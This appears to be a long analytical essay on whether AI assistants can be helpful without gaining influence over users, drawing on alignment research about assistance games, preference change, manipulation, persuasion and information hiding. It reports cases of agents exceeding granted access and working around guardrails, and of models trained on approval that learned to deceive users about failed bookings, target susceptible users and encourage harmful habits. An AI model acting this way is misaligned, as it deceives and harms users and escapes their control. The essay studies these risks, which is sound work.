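# When Being Maximally Helpful Requires Acquiring Influence over the User

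## What it means to help someone and to have influence over them

AI assistants take requests in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines them as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. An assistant can usually do more for a user if it knows her affairs, can reach her accounts and has her trust. These also give it influence over her, meaning the ability to change what she believes, wants, chooses or can do. How much it can help without that influence depends partly on what developers let it do, which is an engineering question, and partly on what counts as help, which is a philosophical one.

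A self-employed translator might connect an assistant to her inbox, calendar and bank account, and tell it that she wants to finish a degree. The assistant can answer clients, send invoices and put study hours in the calendar. It could probably do more for the degree by pressing her to study on evenings when she would rather not, or by hiding mail that distracts her, such as a friend's invitation or an offer of a well-paid rush job. It could also ask for standing access to her accounts, so that it does not have to wait for her to approve each payment, or give good advice for so long that she stops checking it.

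By late 2026, companies were selling or previewing most of the parts of this arrangement. Meta's Muse agent connects to email, calendar, payment and health apps and keeps working when its user is away, according to Paul's (2026) Reuters report, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), its Claude models gained the ability to send email and manage calendars for some business customers in July, and in November American subscribers could link their bank accounts and ask about their finances. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet* describes an agent that handles a person's inbox and messages her when something needs her attention. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared delegating to his company's agents with delegating to a chief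 of staff. The comparison also fits because a chief of staff often decides which papers and visitors reach the boss, though Altman may not have meant this.

There are two opposing views of cases like the translator's. On the entangled view, an assistant cannot become much more helpful without becoming more able to shape or constrain the person it helps. On the separable view, developers can build an assistant that gives nearly all of that help with only the influence its user has knowingly granted and can withdraw.

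### Three meanings of helpfulness

"Helpful" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. For the translator, three broader meanings matter most. An assistant may help her by doing what she asks, by earning her approval, or by serving her interests. Each meaning makes a different kind of influence useful.

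Even doing what she asks, which sounds like the safest of these, gives an assistant a use for access. A familiar problem is that it can take instructions too literally. Gabriel recalls a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and circled endlessly, scoring well but never finishing the race. An assistant that took "help me finish my degree" just as literally might enrol the translator in the easiest courses left on the list. To act on what she means, it has to know a good deal about her: why she wants the degree, how much income she can afford to lose, and which clients she must not offend. It also has to be able to act, and each further permission lets it carry out more instructions with fewer interruptions.

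Approval is the easiest thing for a developer to measure, through ratings, renewals and thumbs-up buttons, but even in short encounters users can rate worse help more highly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one language model: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two whose instructions made them mildly or strongly flattering, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. The researchers then randomly assigned about 400 people to one of the four versions, for policy discussions or feedback on emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

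Extra flattery did not earn significantly higher ratings than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. The gap in ratings came from users marking down the frank version, and there was no sign that more and more agreement keeps raising approval. The flattering versions also didn't change people's opinions more often. The frank version, which people liked least, was more likely than the baseline to leave them less confident in some of their opinions. Sessions were short and the researchers varied only the instructions, so the study cannot show what happens over a year of daily use. It does show that an assistant can lose approval by being frank. If the translator asks whether her essay is ready to hand in, "yes" will probably please her more than a list of faults. An assistant that seeks her approval therefore has reason to spare her bad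 news and to encourage her to feel comfortable trusting it without checking.

Serving her interests avoids that problem but creates another, because her interests may conflict with what she chooses. People's choices are a poor guide to what is good for them, since they choose harmful things out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. And as Gabriel notes, following the economist Amartya Sen, people who have had few opportunities may come to want little. A translator who has heard for years that university is for other people may say she is content with one course a year. An assistant that serves her interests has a reason to argue with her, and perhaps to hide the rush job from her until the exam is over. By 2020 developers were already releasing assistants that nudged people towards better food and more saving, according to *AI loyalty* (2020), a paper on whose side an assistant should be.

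But whose account of her interests should the assistant use? The usual lists of what makes a life go well include health, education, friendship and autonomy, and these conflict. If the translator finishes her degree this year, she may lose sleep, clients and most of her evenings. Gabriel and colleagues criticise the widely used standard that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless because it treats such conflicts within one person as superficial. Someone has to decide which part of her well-being comes first, and if the assistant decides, it has already steered her. Asking what she would want if she were fully informed raises the same problem, since someone must choose how to correct her actual wishes. Developers' own documents still lean towards interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's norms for its models, rejects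 both naive instruction-following and pleasing the user as accounts of helpfulness.

### Power for the user and influence over her

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. Delegating a task always gives the agent some power. The translator's assistant needs access to her money to pay a bill, and a password or budget that it holds for this purpose is power on her behalf. She benefits from it and can take it back. Influence over her, by contrast, acts on her own beliefs, wishes, choices or options. The same bank login can be used for both. The assistant uses power on her behalf when it pays the electricity bill she told it to pay, but if it pays next term's tuition while she is still making up her mind, it has made her decision for her.

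Influence over a person need not be sinister, since people sometimes ask for it, as when they hire a coach. The important distinction is between influence that a person grants, knowing roughly what she is granting, and influence that the assistant takes. Paul's report on Muse describes both. Users choose which apps the agent connects to and can revoke access at any time, which is a fairly clean case of granting. But Meta employees testing the product reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In another case, someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and it worked around its guardrails and exposed a person's private photos. The agent went beyond what its user had granted in order to finish a job, and we need not suppose that it wanted the photos for some other purpose.

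Influence can take many forms, but four cover the ways in which the translator's assistant might help her more.

| Kind of influence | The translator grants it | The assistant takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: changing what she chooses | She asks it to argue with her when she skips a study night | It saves its reminders for moments when she feels guilty, and never tells her |
| Filtering: deciding what she sees | She has it hold newsletters until Friday, in a folder she can open | It hides a friend's invitation because an exam is near |
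| Access: permissions and knowledge of her affairs | She lets it pay invoices below a limit she has set | It keeps a bank login after the single payment that required one |
| Reliance: her following its advice without forming a judgment of her own | She leaves the sorting of receipts to it and checks a few each month | It gives confident answers and omits the reasons she would need to check them |

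Reliance fits this table worst. The translator grants or cancels access at a definite moment, but her reliance builds up through many small decisions not to check, which she may never notice making. It is also harder to undo, since she can cancel a password in a minute, but getting back the habit of doing her own accounts could take months. *AI loyalty* discusses the related worry that people who rely on assistants for practical tasks may lose some of their ability to manage without them.

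Power-seeking means acquiring or keeping influence or resources beyond what the task needs and the user has granted. Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* instead defines the limit by what the system's designers intended, and counts making people more reliant on a system as one example when the designers did not intend it. Much of that report concerns AI systems with badly chosen goals and relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. For an assistant with one user, the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. If a subscription company wanted its customers to become dependent, an assistant that made them so would be doing what its designers intended, but it would also be gaining influence the user never granted. Gabriel and colleagues allow for this case because their list of ways an assistant can go wrong separates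 favouring the developer at the user's expense from favouring the AI system at the user's expense.

### Reward, policy and training on approval

Most formal work on these questions uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Researchers use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, to set how much later rewards count. A reward rₜ that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so the system tries to maximise the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

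Small differences in γ matter a great deal for someone with a long project. Suppose each step is a month and the translator will graduate in three years. With γ = 0.99, the degree keeps about 70% of its value in the assistant's calculations today, so the assistant would find a good deal of nagging about her studies worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, the degree keeps about 2%, so almost any irritation she feels this week outweighs it, and the assistant would rarely trouble her about studying.

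No one can write a formula that scores how good an answer to an email is, so developers train assistants on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to build a preference model, a second program that predicts how well people would like an unrated answer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, classes this among methods that optimise for the satisfaction of preferences, and treats preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets. The method therefore optimises directly for only one of the three meanings of helpfulness, approval, and serves the other two only as far as the raters reward them.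 The raters are also strangers to the translator, and Gabriel and colleagues point out that raters' preferences can end up governing how a model treats users quite unlike them.

### Assistance games

An assistance game describes help without assuming that anyone can write down the user's goal in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea as a game for two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ (theta), which stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ at the start, while the robot has a prior belief, which is a probability for each value θ might take. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act and collect the shared reward, and the robot learns something about θ from what the human did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026)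 still starts from an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not, but its robot sees the human's move before choosing its own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers that θ is below one half, takes the average, 0.25, as its estimate, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02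 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. They prove that acting as if alone is not, in general, the human's best policy. Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either behavior.

For the translator, θ might be how much weight she gives the degree relative to income and free evenings. An assistant in such a game has no reward apart from hers, so it gains nothing by favouring itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the employee in economists' models, who has desires of his own. In their account, misalignment in AI comes entirely from the principal knowing things the agent does not. The assistance game is therefore a demanding test of the separable view, because selfishness cannot explain any influence the assistant still gains over the translator.

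The definition also holds θ constant throughout the game, so the assistant can change what the translator sees and what she is able to do, but not how much she wants the degree. Real people's goals can change. After a year of steady encouragement, she might want the degree far more than she did at the start, and there is no way in the model to judge whether the assistant had helped her pursue her original goal or given her a different one.

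## Steering a person's choices

An assistant rewarded for carrying out a translator's instructions can do better by working harder or by getting her to ask for less. *User maximization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that picks the policy most likely to fulfil its user's instructions. If the calculation treats those instructions as fixed, the system can raise that probability only by getting better at the job. But if the instructions are a variable in the quantity it maximises, its developers have in effect told it to steer the user towards easier instructions.

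Suppose the translator is deciding whether to take four courses this year or one. The assistant can get her through four with probability 0.6 and through one with probability 0.95. Without the assistant's influence, she would ask for help with four courses with probability 0.9, so the assistant would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.64. If the assistant made a few discouraging remarks about her workload, the probability that she asks for help with only one course might rise to 0.8. The assistant's success rate would then rise to 0.88, even though it would be no better at helping her with either course load.

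The remarks could all be true, and a sensible friend might make them too. But the friend would stop on learning how badly she wanted to try, while the assistant would gain by continuing. Whether advice has become control therefore depends on both what the adviser says and what the adviser gains when she follows it. Analysing that gain requires a model in which her wishes can change.

### Preferences that an assistant can change

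In an assistance game, the user's goal, θ, stays constant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it change. The paper starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule for how likely each next state is, and one reward function. In the paper's version, θ is the person's whole "cognitive state", including her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, so an action can change both the world and the person who judges it.

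With a single reward function, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. When there are several, the best policy for the translator today may be a terrible one for her in June. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. The developer then has to choose which of the person's reward functions to use to score each step. A developer who trains a system on clicks or ratings has made this moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

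They say a policy influences the person if it changes how her θ is likely to develop compared with an assistant that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences her. The definition is neutral, so a useful reminder could count as influence. It also depends on what "doing nothing" means. For the translator, it might mean a silent assistant, a rival product or a paper diary.

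### Which version of the person to satisfy

In the paper's simplest example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system stops showing him the theories, he returns to his natural state. Assuming he scores inaction at 0 in that state, we can compare two policies over ten steps.

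| Whose preferences score each step | Conspiracy theories at every step | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |

Scoring each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment can reward the system for influencing him, even though it sounds respectful. A recommendation system does roughly this when it learns from clicks. Over H steps, the influence adds 100 × (H − 2) to the total score, which is zero at two steps and positive from the third. If the system discounts the future instead of stopping at a fixed step, the influence adds −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above one half, so only a system that discounts the future very steeply would leave Bob alone.

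Scoring everything by his final preferences is worse, because it ignores his original objection and rewards influencing him even if there is only one step. The rationale for this objective is that people judge best in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles it, since raters judge an answer after reading it. By then, an answer that flatters them or hides its mistakes may already have affected their judgment.

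Using Bob's starting preferences gives the right result in the table, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, this objective rewards the system for keeping him one and for pulling him back if he drifts away. Asking him again later may not help, since by then he may just repeat the request. A therapy chatbot could go wrong in the same way if it learned a user's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought.

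Serving a person's starting preferences can even lead an assistant to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step of his new life at −10, but an assistant serving his original ambition would keep urging him on. The translator could end up in the same position if her degree leads to work she cannot stand.

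Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives, each with a drawback. One scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the assistant. This lets her change, but it doesn't aim to help her grow beyond what she would have managed alone, and an assistant following it can still push Derek into poetry. Another uses her preferences at each moment but forbids any policy that alters how they develop. In most of their examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. A developer could also pick one privileged set of preferences, such as those of an ideally informed self, but would have to defend the choice. Derek's case shows that serving one set of preferences can mean moving a person away from it.

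Making the assistant consider only the next step would rule out slow campaigns to influence the person, because a system cannot learn a twenty-step plan if its training rewards only one step. A theorem in the paper seems to support short horizons. It covers a simplified world in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without the change by some fixed margin, then an objective based on her preferences at each moment will favour changing her once the horizon is long enough. But a system that ignores the future has more reason to use clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click now even though it loses the reader's trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

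The most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out harm to any version of her, by that version's own standards, but it also rules out a great deal of help. If one possible future version of the translator would rather have her evenings free and resents reminders, the assistant may not send any, even those she asks for now.

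These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another through changes in preferences without a theory of how to do it. Perhaps most importantly, they observe that a different story can fit the same numbers. Suppose a friend drags a woman out for her first run, which she scores at −100, and she becomes a keen runner who scores every later run at +100. Most people would forgive the friend, though the numbers are the same as in Bob's case. To tell the two cases apart, we need facts that aren't in the numbers, such as whether she knew what the friend was doing and whether she had agreed to it.

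### When influence counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on four criteria, but it does not settle on a definition of its own.

- **Incentive.** Changing the person would raise the reward the system receives in training. In a diagram of causes, a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the person's state of mind, as it does from the gloomy remarks to the assistant's success rate.
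- **Intent.** An observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness, but it is hard to check in a language model, whose picture of the world is implicit.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm.** She ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been, which again requires a baseline.

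Incentive and intent mostly help to predict manipulation, since a system may never act on an incentive, or may mislead someone by accident. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, a person who knows about the influence is open to persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it, and is being coerced if she does not. They are less sure that manipulation must be harmful, because some influence that bypasses a person's reasoning seems to benefit her. They give the example of changing the default on a form, which can greatly increase the number of registered organ donors.

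Suppose that in September a translator asks an assistant to hold her to her own plan by turning down all weeknight invitations until her exams. In November she tells it to accept one. If it refuses, it is not manipulating her, because she knows what it is doing and why. But she no longer agrees to it, which brings the refusal closer to coercion, in the sense of leaving someone only one acceptable choice. How close depends on whether she can easily accept without the assistant's help. She can write the reply herself in a minute if it merely declines to do so, but she may have no easy way to accept if it controls her inbox and calendar.

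The 2024 paper begins with a similar case, in which a woman asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then wants to order some. No objective in that paper settles which request the assistant should follow. A practical answer is to agree in September on what will count as changing her mind, such as repeating the request after a night's sleep. If she later rejects that rule too, the assistant should give way, because otherwise she could not take back the influence she gave it.

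A tutor who gets a bored twelve-year-old to love mathematics deliberately changes what the child values. Carroll and colleagues point out that software for choosing the order of maths exercises would be useless if it had no effect on its pupils, so an incentive and intent to influence them cannot be enough to condemn it. Whether the tutor's influence is covert is harder to judge, because the pupil may realise that the tutor hopes to interest her but have no idea what it is like to care about proofs. Her gratitude afterwards does not settle whether the influence was acceptable, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would be grateful too.

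One suggestion in the 2023 paper is to ask people beforehand what influence they want and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Requiring a yes both times sorts the examples fairly well. Bob says no beforehand, Derek says no afterwards, and an adult who enrols in a maths course and is glad of it says yes twice. A reluctant child would say no at first, but we usually let her parents answer for her. Nobody has the right to answer for the translator, so an assistant that tries to make her more ambitious without asking can't be excused by comparing it to a tutor.

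The third case is an adviser who truthfully presents only the best option. The translator asks which degree programme would suit her, and the adviser accurately describes just one of seven. People can manipulate others with true statements, for example by mentioning recent crashes to keep a friend off a plane. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. The translator can inspect the reasons for the one programme, but she cannot compare it with six she has never heard of.

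If she knows that the other six courses exist and can ask about them, she has delegated the shortlist and saved herself an evening. If she thinks there is only one, the adviser has made the decision and let her believe it was hers. The steering is hidden only in the second case, though she may end up on the same excellent course in both. Advice can also become control when she knows about the steering but cannot stop it, as when an assistant openly refuses to release her from her plan.

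### Training on users' approval

This can happen without developers intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

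The experiment simulated four kinds of conversation in which harmful behaviour could earn approval. Some users wanted support for a destructive habit, and others wanted agreement with their politics. Some were unsure whether to do something risky, and the simulation made them enjoy it if they went ahead. The rest asked for bookings, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Before training, the model almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged a chef to take heroin before a critic's visit, played down the danger of skipping a transplant drug, and reported bookings it had not made.

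Instead of lying about a failed booking, the model sometimes questioned whether the user really wanted to travel, given the weather. The Arbital entry predicts this behavior, since a user who drops the request has no reason to complain about the failed booking.

Most people who seek help with an addiction would probably not reward a model for encouraging it, so the researchers also ran a version in which only a few users did. The model could read notes about each user's history and character. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll explained that the susceptible users' notes described them as dependent on the therapist's advice. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. When the notes described a user called Mateo as independent, the model praised him for admitting that his temper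 was hurting his marriage, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his wife should be more submissive.

This bears on the separable view because an assistant that knows the translator well can use the same notes to tailor its help and to work out which kinds of bad help she would reward.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model switched from lying to subtler tactics. When it could not get tickets for a film festival, it suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring and that the user could try a shorter film first. In his talk, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after developers remove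 each behaviour it produces.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training, and adding safety examples could improve a model's scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

The researchers created the susceptible users themselves, so their experiments cannot show how many such people exist. The main model was also small, and training over longer conversations was too unstable to reveal much. Results with real people are mixed. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, from the same period, that found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks with human raters. In Naveed and Fain's later experiment, a more flattering model did not earn higher ratings than an ordinary one. But only about 100 people used each version, so if 2% were susceptible, that would be about two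 people, too few to noticeably change the average rating.

### How far AI can move people

An incentive to steer people matters only if the assistant can steer them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further.

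The AI still led coached debaters, even when they could see what it would have written in their place. That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Much of its advantage seems to come from supplying more information, which requires no special insight into the listener.

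AI also increased donations in another experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect from those conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

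A single conversation with a stranger is a poor model of an assistant that someone uses every day. In a study closer to daily use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot, the second used one that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

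This does not show that hiding an argument weakens it, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and most people probably do not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The translator's assistant would have an opportunity every evening. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. Their point applies less to an assistant whose user has asked it to argue with her.

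The gap between 1 and 21 points is fairly encouraging for the separable view. If open argument works this well, an assistant that the translator has asked to defend her study nights may lose little by doing it openly. Telling people that the assistant is trying to influence them could still weaken the effect, and the evidence is divided. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a warning did not detectably reduce an AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people the chatbot's actual instructions did reduce persuasion on policy questions.

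A persuader can be open about trying to change someone's mind and still make false arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether people felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with about 4,000 Americans. The systems could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated those that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them. Instructing a system to give only accurate information made it far less able to promote conspiracies.

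Developers can therefore remove much harmful persuasion with one instruction, but they cannot remove influence that way. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that was not instructed to persuade and only offered relevant facts and counterarguments still lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. An honest assistant that answers the translator's questions about her degree will change her mind about some things whether or not she asked it to.

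## Deciding what a person gets to see

An assistant that sorts a translator's mail can change what she does without arguing for anything. If it leaves a friend's invitation out of her morning summary, she will probably stay in and study. Any assistant that summarises, ranks or sorts can affect people's choices in a similar way, because a summary has to leave something out.

### When more information helps

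There is a simple argument against hiding anything from a person who is deciding alone. Suppose a client offers the translator a rush job for next week. Taking it is worth 4 if her exam is later in the month and −6 if the exam is next week, and she thinks the two equally likely. Turning it down is worth 0. If she decides without checking the date, taking the job is worth −1 on average, so she turns it down. If she can look up the date for free, she takes the job only if the exam is later, and her average rises from 0 to 2. Looking cannot hurt her, since she could ignore the date and still turn the job down.

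Philosophers call the general result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good. If U(a) is the value of an act a, and x is whatever she might learn, then max E[U(a)] ≤ E[max E[U(a) | x]]. The left side is the best she can do on average if she chooses now, and the right side is the best she can do on average if she learns x first. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false, and that looking first is rational only when it makes what you do depend on the answer to a question, as checking the exam date does.

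The theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to what she learns. Two freelancers, for example, might agree to share their earnings if either falls ill. If both find out in advance which of them will fall ill, the healthy one has no reason to sign, so beforehand both would have preferred not to know. The theorem also assumes that she makes no mistakes in using the information, although people do make such mistakes.

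*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly aligned assistant must sometimes hide things from the person it helps. The first problem can therefore arise even when the assistant shares her goal and has nothing to gain at her expense.

### Observation interference

In the original assistance game, both players see the full state of the world, but in a partially observable assistance game, each may see only part of it. This version adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule, O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ), for the probability that the human observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ after their actions, aᴴ and aᴬ, lead to state s′. The rule includes the assistant's action, so that action can affect what the human sees as well as what happens. Each player's policy can use only their own past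 observations and actions. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair earns a higher expected total reward.

Emmons and colleagues define hiding by comparing signals. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who received the first could produce the second from it without knowing the true state. Formally, a signal P gives the probability P(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. It is at least as informative as P̂ if there is a function F, possibly random, that turns an observation drawn from P(· | s) into one distributed as P̂(· | s) for every s. Anyone who has the translator's full inbox can produce the version without the invitation by deleting a line. The full inbox is strictly more informative because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from that version.

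An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a strictly more informative signal regardless of what she did. The "same effect" condition excludes ordinary trade-offs, so an assistant that is too busy rebooking her train to forward a letter is not interfering. The definition ignores what she already knows, so hiding a second copy of a letter she has read would count as interference. Emmons and colleagues think this flaw is minor because none of their examples depends on it.

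They avoid the word "deception" because the human's beliefs can stay calibrated if she knows the assistant's policy, meaning that things she considers 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Suppose friends invite the translator out in three weeks out of ten, and her assistant hides all invitations before an exam. If she knows this and sees no invitations, she thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody asked. She is less certain than she could be, but she is not wrong. If she doesn't know, she concludes that nobody asked. She doesn't need to know the policy for certain, but her guesses about it do need to be well calibrated.

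### Three reasons to hide something

In the simplest case, an assistant can share what it knows only by removing entries from a list. A programmer asks which versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, are available. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant can see which ones work. She installs one version from the list and scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If the list shows four versions and only one works, she will be right a quarter of the time with the full list and every time if the assistant removes the other three. In this game, every optimal pair of policies involves interference. The programmer doesn't need a prearranged code for reading the list, since she can take it at face value.

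If the assistant has no private information, it never needs to interfere with what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where someone has turned logging off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or skip it for 0. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she skips it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. The optimal assistant reveals its failures. Training on approval can instead teach an assistant to hide them, as it did with the models that concealed failed bookings.

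An assistant can also hide information to learn what someone wants. In another example, a woman has to choose between two computers for a job, and her assistant will later choose one for her. She cares a lot whether a machine specialises in graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about which company made the processor. Her first choice is worth up to 1 point and the later one up to 10. If both machines on offer have ordinary processors, the assistant can learn only which company she prefers. It can instead make one of them look like a graphics machine and watch what she picks. If the assistant starts out knowing nothing about either preference, she loses about half a point now and gains about five points later.

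Most people would call that a lie. The assistant could ask her instead. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be tiresome when there are many. But the disguised menu reveals one general preference that the assistant can reuse, and a single question would reveal it too. I expect the trick to work better than asking only when people can't say what they want or won't answer.

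The remaining incentive comes from human error, and it can exist even if neither side has private information. The error is described by Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of error-prone choice in which the probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(βU(a)). When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she almost always chooses the best option. She makes mistakes most often when the options look close in value.

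A programmer has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which reveals which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary that reveals only which is better. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4, the average. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

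| What she reads | Apparent gap | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, when the gap is large | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the gap is small | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual's two cases average 3.86, about 0.07 less than the summary. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The summary does better because it hides that the choice sometimes hardly matters, so she never gets careless.

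The argument for hiding things fails for people who make many mistakes. With β = 0.5, such a person earns 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary. A very careless person benefits from learning that a choice is worth 7 because she then concentrates on the choices that matter most. A careful person already gets those choices right and errs mostly on the small ones. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this for signals that reveal only how much better the best option is. In this model, an assistant that withholds details because its user is easily confused will therefore sometimes leave her worse off.

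### When hiding is unnecessary

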